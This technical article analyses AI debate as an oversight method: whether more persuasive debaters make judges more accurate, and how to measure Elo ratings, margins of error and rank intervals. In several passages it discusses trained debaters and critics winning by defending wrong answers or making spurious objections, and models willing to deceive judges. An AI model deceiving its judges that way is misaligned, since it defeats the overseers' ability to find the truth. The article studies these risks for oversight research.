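On tasks with hidden texts, Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, although the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study. On text-only tasks without hidden information, ratings and judge accuracy varied less and had little relationship to each other. Kenton and colleagues had only five debaters, each making a single opening argument, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. But letting Gemini Pro 1.5 choose the best of four arguments raised its rating without significantly improving judge accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between the two.

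A small replication on school mathematics questions had a similar result. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. The replication had seven debaters and four judges, and its ratings came from a full round-robin. Debaters defended either a correct solution or a generated wrong one, and the judges could see the whole problem.

Judges' mistakes suggest why the results differ. Khan and colleagues read every transcript on which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, and found that in 67% of them the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. A better debater would probably have won many of these. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, all without hidden texts. Of the 12 on a test of formal logic, 11 went wrong because the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw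 correctly. A better debater doesn't help much if the judge can't follow a correct objection.

Arnesen and colleagues add that even in Khan and colleagues' results, the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters. Including weak debaters in a plot can produce a clear upward line without showing that further improvement at the top would help, and the top of the range matters most for supervising future models.

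### Newer experiments

More recent studies mostly train or test critics, which argue about another model's solution, instead of rating debaters that defend assigned answers. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment on mathematics, the solution-writing model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

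Together with the judge's longer-lasting reliability, this supports debate as a training method, but it doesn't show that critics who win more are more truthful. In the same paper, Kenton and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies that give reason to doubt that they are. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, which made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several critiques as a substitute for training. Having a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic more persuasive added little.

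In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) extended their work on programming and logic to mathematics. Their critic first decides for itself whether the proposed solution is right, so it isn't a debater in the usual sense. Adding the critic helped in five of eight combinations of task and models, compared with having only the model that wrote the solution explain it. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, without rejecting more correct ones.

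The judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the critic was right. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge correctly classified a 0.875 share of cases when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain some of this difference, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges were often just accepting the critic's opinion. A persuasive critic helps such a judge when the critic is right and misleads it when the critic is wrong, and a persuasiveness rating wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

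### Persuasiveness and truthfulness

A debater's rating rises whenever it convinces the judge more often, even if it does so by defending wrong answers better. For example, training raised the implied overall rating of the debater in Arnesen and colleagues' study by about 262 points. If judge accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which would match the reported 4-point gain, the correct-side advantage would have grown by only 39 points. The debater would then have gained about 282 points when defending correct answers and about 242 when defending incorrect ones.

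These figures are rough, particularly because the win rates count side-swapped pairs of debates while judge accuracy counts single debates. But they show how training can make a model much better at defending falsehoods and still make the judge more accurate. In self-play, the same trained model argues both sides, so whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on which side gained more. If the trained model argued for a wrong answer against an opponent that hadn't improved, the judge would be much easier to mislead.

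Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the content of the arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a six-player tournament in which they asked the same models for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with length.

A rating also doesn't measure how often a model would choose the truth if nobody assigned it a side. Kenton and colleagues studied this separately by letting a debater defend whichever answer it preferred. It chose the correct one on 88% of questions with hidden texts, 84% of text-only questions without hidden texts and 71% of questions with images. A model could choose correctly more often than its rivals and still have a low rating because it argued badly or refused to argue for answers it thought were wrong.

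### Why not optimise accuracy directly?

Khan and colleagues recommend optimising debaters' ratings rather than judge accuracy, even if the aim is for judges to find the truth. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and a debater arguing for the wrong answer can raise accuracy by giving up.

Companies train their models to be honest, and models assigned a wrong answer sometimes concede or admit an error they were supposed to hide, which makes it easy for the judge to find the correct answer. Suppose two models both win 70% of their debates against a typical opponent when they have the correct answer. With the wrong answer, one wins 30% and the other always concedes. When the conceding model debates itself, the judge is always right. When the other model debates itself, the judge would be right about 70% of the time. But the conceding model wins only 35% of its debates overall, compared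 with 50% for the other, so its rating is about 108 points lower.

The perfect accuracy would be useless in practice, because debate is meant for questions where the model may not know the answer either. A model that concedes whenever it *believes* its side is wrong only passes its own opinion on to the judge. If that opinion is mistaken, the model will concede when it is assigned the correct answer, and the judge will confidently choose the wrong one.

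Concessions are easy to cause by accident. Rewording a small part of the instructions for consultants led to concessions on an additional 3% of questions. Having another model criticise a debater's draft also made concessions more common, because the criticism sometimes included requests for evidence that didn't exist for a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by repeating the assigned answer, telling debaters not to concede and allowing them to ignore unhelpful criticism. They also gave both debaters the same instructions, since telling a model that its answer was wrong made it more likely to concede.

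How well a model can argue for a wrong answer also depends on the questions. A long story usually contains some passages that seem to support the most tempting wrong answer, and a debater can use them. On general knowledge and mathematics tests, a convincing case for the wrong answer is often hard to construct, and changing the instructions didn't stop the models from undermining themselves. Comparing correct-side and incorrect-side ratings can help reveal this, because a model that often concedes will have an unusually low incorrect-side rating. Researchers still have to read the transcripts to find out whether it conceded or just argued badly.

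The correct-side advantage may come partly from honesty training. Most of the debaters in these studies had been through it, and they may have done worse with wrong answers partly because they were reluctant to defend them. A model willing to deceive might gain less from arguing the correct side, or nothing. Arnesen and colleagues' result is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry, since they rewarded their debater for winning with either answer and judge accuracy still rose. But their debater was a small model arguing about short stories, and it may not have learned the more effective ways to deceive a judge.

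## How many debates a ranking needs

Many neighbouring debaters in these rankings are only 20 or 30 points apart, and luck alone can produce gaps of that size. The gap luck can produce depends on the number of debates, how evenly matched the debaters are and how many debates share a question.

### The margin on one pairing

Suppose two debaters meet on n questions and swap sides on each, and every side-swapped pair counts as one win or loss. If the results are independent and the true win rate is p, the observed win rate has a standard error of

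√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the observed win rate will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Arnesen and colleagues' test set had 433 questions. With 433 pairs and two equal debaters, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% margin is 4.7 points.

The slope of the Elo curve converts this margin into rating points. A small change in the win rate changes the rating gap by 400/(ln 10 × p(1 − p)) times as much, which at 50% is about 7 rating points per percentage point. The margin of 4.7 percentage points is therefore about 33 rating points. The two steps combine into one formula:

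95% margin in rating points ≈ 340 / √(n × p(1 − p))

For equal debaters this is 681/√n, so halving the margin takes four times as many debates.

Measuring the gap between two models with a margin of error of 10 Elo points takes about 4,600 side-swapped pairs, or 9,200 debates. If the true gap is 10 points, a tournament of that size will still fail to distinguish it from zero about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about twice as many pairs.

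| True gap | Win rate | Pairs for a margin equal to the gap | Pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 190 | 390 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |
| 200 points | 76.0% | 16 | 32 |

The square-root rule also fits published margins. In RankJudge, the benchmark of how well models judge conversations, Tang and colleagues report a margin of 37 points for a mid-table model rated on 652 test items. They also rate the model separately on three subsets of 240, 194 and 218 items. From the 37-point margin, the rule predicts margins of 61, 68 and 64 points for the subsets, and the published margins are 60, 68 and 62.

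### Lopsided pairings and indirect evidence

When one debater is much better than the other, the margin of error on the win rate shrinks, but the margin on the rating gap grows. The next table again assumes 433 pairs.

| True win rate | Margin on the win rate | Margin on the rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 4.7 percentage points | 33 rating points |
| 76.0% | 4.0 | 38 |
| 90.9% | 2.7 | 57 |
| 99.0% | 0.9 | 165 |

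At a 99% win rate, only four or five of the 433 results are likely to be losses, so one loss more or less changes the estimated rating gap considerably. The same effect appears in RankJudge, where the margin of error is 80 points for the top model and 45 for the bottom model, compared with 37 in the middle.

A round-robin narrows the margins because it adds indirect evidence. If A and B have both debated C, the difference between their results against C provides another estimate of the gap between A and B. It contains the errors of two pairings, so it is worth half as much as a direct pairing. With k debaters of similar strength there are k − 2 such detours, and the total evidence is worth

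1 + (k − 2)/2 = k/2 direct pairings

In a pool of k models, the margin on a difference is therefore multiplied by √(2/k). With 433 pairs per pairing, it falls from 33 points to 23 in a pool of four and to 10 in a pool of twenty. This reduction is valid only if A's lead over B equals A's lead over C minus B's lead over C, which would not hold if results were cyclic.

### Debates that share a question

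All these margins assume independent results. But in a real tournament every pairing debates the same questions, so a debater that misreads a story will probably lose to several opponents on that story.

In Cao and Zhao's benchmark, each model had 1,000 debates but only 50 different questions. If the debates were independent, the margin on a 50% win rate would be 3.1 percentage points. But if a model's results on the same question have a correlation of just 0.1, then with 20 debates per question the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the margin becomes 5.3 points. Adding opponents would help little, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 4.4 points if the 50 questions stayed the same.

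Questions can also be related. QuALITY has several questions about each text, so one misreading may affect a debater's results on two of them.

The two debates in a side-swapped pair are also linked, which can make the true margin larger or smaller. A debater that understands the story better tends to win both, but if one answer is much easier to defend, each debater tends to win once. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had a similar link in their data when calculating judge accuracy, because they had asked most questions twice with the answers in a different order. They averaged the two results and treated each question as one observation.

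Several verdicts on one transcript add even less information. Three verdicts with a correlation of 0.8 contain about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. Carro and colleagues collected 3,480 verdicts from 1,740 simultaneous debates, but these debates covered only 145 questions, so 145 is the safest sample size for any one pairing.

Even a new debate on an old question may add little information. Kenton and colleagues tested this by generating new debates with the answer order reversed. Judge accuracy didn't change significantly and its variance fell only slightly, so they concluded that randomising the order was enough. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add more questions than to collect more verdicts per question.

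The right unit also depends on what the ranking is meant to cover. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, every model had a clear rank. When they instead treated the 57 subjects as the observations, sampled from a larger set of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis describes only that exam. A debate ranking based on one set of stories has the same limitation if researchers want to apply it to other kinds of question.

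### Resampling whole questions

The simplest remedy is a bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly draw new datasets from their own results. To respect the links between debates, they draw questions and not single debates:

1. List the questions, say 433 of them.
2. Draw 433 questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. For every question drawn, include all its results: every pairing, both sides and all verdicts.
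4. Fit the ratings again and record them, along with the differences between them.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the recorded values as the interval.

Suppose a debater did badly against everyone on a few stories. Resampling by story will leave those stories out of some resamples and repeat them in others, so the debater's rating will vary. Resampling individual debates would hide this variation. Kenton and colleagues used 500 resamples for their debater ratings, but they don't say in their description of the calculation whether they drew debates or questions.

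Neither version detects a judge's systematic bias, which, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* points out, is the same in every resample.

### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can also calculate the margins directly. Tang and colleagues give a complete method for RankJudge, where all 21 models answer the same items and an ambiguous item can mislead many of them at once. They group the results by item. For debates, the groups would be questions:

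1. Fit the ratings and calculate the predicted chance σ that the first debater wins each debate.
2. Build a table I with a row and a column for each debater. For every debate, add σ(1 − σ) to the two debaters' diagonal entries and subtract it from the two entries where they meet. This measures how informative the debates are.
3. Calculate each debate's residual, which is the result (1 or 0) minus σ.
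4. For each question, make a list s with one number per debater. Add each residual to the first debater's number and subtract it from the second's.
5. Multiply each list by itself to form a table, ssᵀ, and add up these tables over all questions to get B.
6. Calculate V = I⁺BI⁺, where I⁺ is the pseudoinverse of I. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist, because the ratings have no natural zero point.
7. A rating's standard error is 173.7 × √Vii. For the difference between two ratings it is 173.7 × √(Vii + Vjj − 2Vij).

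The fourth step causes the difference because residuals with the same sign on a question add up before they are squared, while residuals with opposite signs cancel.

Suppose A and B hold two debates on each of 100 questions, and A wins 110 of the 200. The estimated gap is 35 Elo points however the wins are spread over the questions, but the margin of error depends on how they are spread.

| How the debates went | Margin if debates were independent | Margin clustered by question |
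|---|---|---|
| A won both debates on 55 questions, B won both on 45 | 48 points | 68 points |
| A won both on 10 questions, and they split the other 90 | 48 points | 21 points |

The first result could easily be luck, but in the second case A is clearly better, because B never won both debates on a question. Both results would look inconclusive in an analysis that ignored which debates shared a question.

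Lopsided questions are worse for ranking debaters, despite the narrow margin in the second case, because they also shrink the gap in win rates. If arguing the easier side is worth 400 points, detecting a 100-point difference in skill takes about three times as many questions as it would if both sides were equally easy.

Clustering needs a reasonably large number of questions. With only a few dozen, the calculated margins tend to be too small.

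### How the zero point changes the margins

A rating's margin depends on where zero is set. With four debaters of similar strength and 433 independent pairs per pairing, every rating has a margin of about 14 points if zero is the pool's average. If debater D's rating is set to zero instead, D has no margin and the other three have margins of 23 points each.

The difference between any two debaters has a margin of 23 points either way. A report that changes the zero point can make its error bars look much better or worse without having learned anything new about the debaters. (The pseudoinverse in Tang and colleagues' method gives margins relative to the average.)

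### From ratings to ranks

Readers who compare two debaters by checking whether their error bars overlap, as many do, can miss a real difference. With D as the zero point, A and B each have a margin of 23 points, so their bars overlap whenever they are less than 46 points apart. The margin on their difference is also only 23 points, so a gap of 40 is clear evidence that one is better. If the bars don't overlap, the two debaters do differ, at least when the reader had only that one comparison in mind.

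Ranks add another problem, because a debater's rank depends on all its differences from the others at once. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, construct intervals for ranks as follows:

1. They estimate the difference between every two models and its standard error.
2. They simulate the errors in all the differences together, many times over, and record the largest one each time, measured in standard errors. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below replaces the usual 1.96.
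3. They treat one model as better than another only if the whole interval for the difference lies on one side of zero.
4. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the size of the pool minus the number that are clearly worse.

With four similar debaters and six differences, the multiplier is about 2.57, which widens the margin on each difference from 23 points to 30. The ranks might then look like this:

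| Debater | Rating | Clearly better than it | Clearly worse than it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | +15 | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | −10 | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | −45 | A, B, C | none | 4 |

A's 25-point lead over B would be enough to rank A above B if that were the only comparison of interest, but not if the researcher wants to be right about all six comparisons.

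Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to ten chatbots, using a dataset of about 140,000 human votes, and let the ratings depend on the type of prompt. Most of the intervals were wide. For prompts tagged only as coding, Qwen-Max came first but could have been as low as fourth, and Claude Sonnet 4 came fourth but could have been anywhere from first to eighth. Exceptions included Grok-4, which was clearly first on prompts tagged as highly specific.

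Ranking the debaters in each bootstrap resample and reporting the middle 95% of those ranks can give intervals that miss the true ranks. In simulations where some models were equally good, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that such intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time. Suppose two debaters are identical but one is ahead by two standard errors through luck. The resamples are drawn from that lucky result, so the same debater comes out ahead in about 98% of them, and its lead looks secure. Neuhof and Benjamini test every pair of models, correct for the number of tests, and count how many others are significantly better or worse than each model. In the same simulations, their intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time.

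With enough debates, even trivial rating gaps become statistically significant. In their paper on benchmarks, Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin of indifference beforehand and testing whether the difference exceeds it. For debaters, this could mean testing whether a gap is larger than 20 points rather than zero.

### Testing whether all debaters are equal

Carro and colleagues compared their fitted ratings with a model in which every debate is a coin flip, and rejected the coin-flip model with p < 10⁻¹⁶. This shows that the four debaters were not all equally persuasive to the judge, but not which ones differed or that the order of the ranking is right.

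A single outstanding debater can produce such a result. Suppose one debater beats each of three identical opponents 70% of the time. With 145 independent results per pairing, the test would typically give a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵, even though chance alone would decide second, third and fourth place. Carro and colleagues' pool had one such debater, o3, which was almost 100 points ahead of the next. The p-value would also be too small if the calculation treated linked results as independent.

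Their tests of the individual pairings are more informative. After discarding ties, they found a significant difference in five of the six pairings in the sequential debates and in all six in the simultaneous ones. The simultaneous debates produced 185 decisive results, or about 31 per pairing if spread evenly. A debater would have to win at least 22 of 31 to pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level.

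The correction for testing several pairings depends on which mistake the researchers want to avoid. Holm's method, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest of six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Carro and colleagues used, is more lenient. It compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.05/6, 2 × 0.05/6, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. With p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, three differences are significant under Holm's method and five under Benjamini-Hochberg.

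Strict corrections require many more debates in large pools. With twenty debaters, dividing 5% by the 190 pairings raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.65, so reaching the same precision takes about three and a half times as many debates.

### Checking published tournaments

Kenton and colleagues (2024) sampled 512 pairings of debates among five debaters, "with each dataset contributing an equal number". This most naturally means 512 in total, which divides evenly into 64 pairings for each of the eight text datasets the ratings cover.

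With about 51 debates per pairing, the margin of error on the difference between two debaters' ratings would be about 60 points on the usual Elo scale, even with the indirect evidence from the other debaters. It would be nearly 100 points for the three datasets with hidden texts, which had 192 debates in total. Splitting each debater into a correct-side and an incorrect-side player leaves fewer than ten hidden-text debates per pairing, too few to rule out even a substantial trend in the correct-side advantage.

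In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic estimate, that a new model can reach "a relatively stable ranking after about 15 debates". Their tournament had 200 debates on 66 Chinese motions. They rated seven versions of Agent4Debate, their system in which four copies of a language model divide up the searching, planning, writing and reviewing. They also rated two simpler systems and a group of ten experienced human debaters, who shared a single rating. An automatic judge evaluated each debate three times, and three human judges voted on it separately.

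Fifteen debates give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points on a 50% win rate, or 176 rating points, even if the opponents' ratings are known exactly. That is enough to detect a very one-sided contest, such as a separate comparison in which Agent4Debate running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 87% of the points against the simpler system on the same model. But under the automatic judge, the seven versions of Agent4Debate were all within 30 points of each other. The first and seventh would have to debate each other about 500 times just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the gap between them.

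The intervals that Zhang and colleagues report are also wide. The top version's interval runs from 18 points below its median rating to 69 above, which covers much of the range of all seven versions' ratings. The interval for the human debaters extends 550 points downward. Zhang and colleagues attribute such wide intervals to low win rates and say they don't significantly affect the evaluation. The humans' interval is probably so wide because they lost every debate in some resamples, which makes their fitted rating arbitrary. They may also have lost every debate in the main results for policy motions, where their rating was 516 under the automatic judge and 1,030 under the human judges.

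Zhang and colleagues conclude that Agent4Debate is comparable to humans. Human judges gave the human debaters 41% of the points in their 30 debates against Agent4Debate. If each debate counts as one result, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the data are consistent with equal skill or with a large advantage for the models. The ten humans averaged three debates each, so the result also depends on which people took part.

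*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with humans. Llama 3.1 405B held 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, and five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time, which is exactly 256 out of 500, so the figure probably counts individual ratings rather than debates. The margin of error would be 4.4 percentage points if all 500 ratings were independent, and 9.8 percentage points, or 68 Elo points, if the five raters of a debate always agreed. The true margin is somewhere in between, so the model could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the average opponent.

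The model also came 6th of 21 on its average performance score. This rank is uncertain because each human had only five debates on average, compared with the model's 100, so a few lucky or unlucky debates could move a human above or below the model. Scores from 0 to 100 contain more information than wins and losses, but five debates are still very few.

Small samples are fine when a study doesn't depend on a precise ranking. Prasad and Nguyen's study didn't, so it could use 11 to 13 debates per model, which give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points on an even win rate. Leaderboards need more precision because their purpose is to rank models. In the earlier example of 35 models and 1,500 side-swapped pairs, the margin on a typical difference between two ratings is about 100 Elo points, before correcting for the 595 possible comparisons. A new model with ten pairs would have a margin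 of at least 215 points on its own rating.

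## Where one rating fails: cyclic results and disagreeing judges

More debates narrow the margins of error, but they can't correct two other problems. The results may not fit a single rating per debater, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The judge may also favor qualities that have little to do with good argument, and a larger tournament only measures those preferences more precisely.

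### A circle of three debaters

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. In a complete round-robin, all three win half their debates, so they get equal ratings and the Elo formula predicts 50% for every pairing. Each prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, however many debates the researchers run.

If A and C never meet, the error is larger. A leads B by 147 points and B leads C by 147, so the fit puts A 294 points above C and predicts that A would win 84.5% of their debates, when A would actually win 30%. The researchers can't detect this error from the data, because the ratings match both observed win rates.

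The next table gives illustrative cases between and beyond these extremes. The ratings are fitted by maximum likelihood, and the true chance that A beats C is 30% in every row.

| Debates between A and C, compared with each other pairing | A's lead over C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 294 points | 84.5% |
| A quarter as many | 143 points | 69.5% |
| Half as many | 70 points | 60.0% |
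| Equally many | 0 points | 50.0% |
| Twice as many | −56 points | 42.0% |

The debaters are the same in every row, but A can finish far ahead of C or behind it depending on the schedule.

One rating can fail even when the results aren't cyclic. In an earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 95%. The order is clear, but the rating gaps don't add up. Direct matches between B and C imply a 147-point lead for B. If the two never meet, the fit must rely on their results against A, which imply a 364-point lead.

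Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that when the gaps don't add up, the ratings always depend on which pairings are scheduled. They consider schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone, so only one chain of opponents links any two players. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the gaps along that chain. If two chains between the same players have different sums, a schedule containing one chain gives different ratings from a schedule containing the other.

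They also proved that any schedule that connects all the players still has exactly one set of best-fitting ratings. The calculation will therefore produce normal-looking ratings even when they describe the results badly.

### Where circles could come from

A judge can be inconsistent on a single question, preferring A's case to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. It may weigh different things in each comparison, such as evidence in one and clarity in another.

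A cycle can also arise with a perfectly consistent judge if the debaters have different strengths. Suppose the debaters rank A, B, C on a third of the questions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. The order is clear on each question, but over the whole set A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Rating the debaters separately on each kind of question would remove the cycle.

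Finally, debaters respond to each other, so one that attacks weak quotations might beat an opponent that quotes carelessly but lose to one that hardly quotes at all. Models can't respond to each other on benchmarks where a judge compares answers they wrote independently, so evidence from those benchmarks may understate the problem for debates.

The best measurements of cyclic results come from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), in which judges compared 20 models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. The researchers counted how often a judge's preferences among three models formed a cycle on a single instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4.0% of instructions for a trio of clearly unequal models and 8.5% for a trio of similar ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they occurred on 21% to 23%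 of instructions in every trio tested. Three coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was not much more consistent than chance.

Much of this came from order bias. Xu and colleagues put an instruction in one group if all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and in a second group if at least one verdict changed. Circles were much more common in the second group, which contained over 96% of the instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some circles even in the first group, so order bias isn't the only cause.

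Judging each comparison in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced cyclic results by 17% to 44% when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because averaging two contradictory verdicts often left a preference close to 50%. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced order bias but produced more cyclic results. Allowing ties increased both order bias and cyclic results.

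These inconsistencies mostly disappeared in the totals. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of the 20 models when both orders were judged, and only a few when one random order was used. The win rates still weren't fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

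Small mismatches like this matter when a benchmark ranks every model by its win rate against one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as that opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They recommend a round-robin with Bradley-Terry ratings instead, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964.

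For larger pools, the researchers propose a schedule called SWIM that needs fewer matches. A new model meets an opponent near its estimated strength, then the researchers refit the ratings and use the new estimate to choose the next opponent. Placing a model on a leaderboard of 20 takes five matches instead of 19. The resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as those from the full round-robin. However, the pool had no cycles between whole models, and a shortened schedule is least likely to go wrong when there are none.

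### What a wrong model still predicts

The assumptions behind Elo are rarely exactly true. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang and colleagues tested them on eight large datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on language models. For most of the datasets, they rated the players on half of the games, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the other half with the first ratings as extra information. If the model were right, the extra information wouldn't improve the fit, but it did. They used a variant of the test for Chatbot Arena, and rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets.

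They then compared how well different systems predict the next game. One alternative gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cyclic results. Another uses the two players' past win rate against each other. Elo or a similar system, such as TrueSkill, predicted best on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 decks and an average of about 4,600 games per deck.

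Tang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A simple model has some error because its assumptions are wrong, while a flexible model has more numbers to estimate and makes larger errors until it has enough data. In their simulations, flexible models did badly when each player had few games and sometimes did better than Elo when each had many.

Khan and colleagues ran 582 debates for each of 40 pairings in their tournament, so the observed win rates are a better guide to those pairings than the ratings are. The other 150 pairings never took place, so the ratings are the best available prediction for them.

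Good predictions on average don't guarantee the right order. Tang and colleagues show that uneven schedules can produce a wrong ranking even when the better player does at least as well against every opponent. Here is an illustration with four debaters, where each entry is the chance that the row debater beats the column debater:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 65% | 92% |
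| B | 45% | – | 60% | 90% |
| C | 35% | 40% | – | 55% |
| D | 8% | 10% | 45% | – |

A beats B and does better than B against both C and D, and a complete round-robin would rank A first. But if the only pairings are A against C, C against D, and B against D, A's rating is 142 points above D's and B's is 382 points above D's, so B finishes 239 points ahead of A.

### Checking the fit pairing by pairing

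Researchers can find most of these problems by comparing the ratings with the results they came from:

1. Fit the ratings and calculate the predicted win rate for every pairing that took place.
2. Subtract the prediction from the observed win rate.
3. Divide the difference by the standard error of the observed win rate, counting questions rather than verdicts.
4. Square these ratios and add them up. If luck explains the misses, the total should be close to the number of pairings minus the number of independent rating gaps.
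5. Look at what the largest misses have in common, such as a model family or a way of selecting arguments.

In the circle of three, each pairing had 433 side-swapped pairs, so each 20-point miss is about nine standard errors, far too large to be luck. By contrast, o3's 76% against Gemini in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates was 4 points above the prediction. With 145 questions, that is just over one standard error.

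A schedule can test whether one rating per debater fits the results only if it has more pairings than independent rating gaps. A round-robin of four debaters has six pairings and three independent gaps, which leaves three comparisons to test the fit. If A meets B and B meets C, but A never meets C, there are two pairings and two gaps, so no comparisons are left. The ratings then fit perfectly by construction, and researchers can't use the fit to check them.

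Khan and colleagues published all 40 win rates from their Swiss tournament, which leaves 21 comparisons to test the fit. The schedule includes nine trios in which all three pairings took place, and none of them is cyclic under any of the three judges. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, adding the gap between first and second to the gap between second and third predicts how often first beat third. Across the nine trios, this prediction misses by 1.8 percentage points on average and 3.7 at most. With 291 questions, luck can easily produce misses of this size.

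This check is limited because Swiss schedules pair debaters close in the rankings. Seven of the nine trios consist of versions of a single model, which probably argue in similar ways. One longer comparison is between different models. The strongest version of GPT-4-Turbo never met the second-weakest version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, but two separate chains of two matches connect them. The gap is 335 points by one chain and 345 by the other, so the two agree closely.

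If a tournament's schedule is incomplete, researchers could test the ratings by adding a few matches between debaters whose ratings are far apart or who come from different companies. They would predict the results from the existing ratings before running the debates. A complete round-robin doesn't need extra matches, because researchers can leave out one pairing at a time and predict its result from the rest.

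Hamilton and colleagues propose a single measure for the whole pool. They convert every win rate to log-odds and split the table into two parts, one that ratings can explain and one that is purely circular. The measure is

(1 + size of the circular part) / (1 + size of the part that ratings explain)

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value above 1 means that the circular part is larger. The circle of three has a value of about 3.1, and the example with win rates of 70%, 70% and 95% has about 0.38. The measure needs a win rate for every pairing, and in Hamilton and colleagues' simulations it took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle firmly. It also gives no indication of which debaters cause the trouble, so the list of misses is usually more useful.

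### The same debates under different judges

Even ratings that fit the results perfectly would describe only one judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts, so any difference in win rates comes from the judges.

Judges differ most obviously in the size of the rating gaps their verdicts produce. In one match, a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its arguments after criticism debated a plain GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude won 86.5% of the verdicts when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 78.7% when Claude 2.1 judged and 70.5% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. These win rates correspond to gaps of 323, 227 and 151 Elo points. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger judges spread the ratings further apart across the tournament. Readers therefore need to know which judge was used to interpret a 100-point gap.

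The judges agreed much more on who won. The table below compares the judges using the published win rates. The correlations use each win rate's distance from 50%. The close matches are the 13 in which GPT-4-Turbo gave both debaters win rates between 45% and 55%.

| Judges | Same winner | Correlation, all 40 matches | Correlation, 13 close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 | 38 of 40 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
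| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34 of 40 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Correlations between judges over a whole tournament are high partly because any reasonable judge can recognise a lopsided match. Agreement inevitably drops somewhat in close matches, where the debaters differ less, but these matches decide the order of neighbouring debaters.

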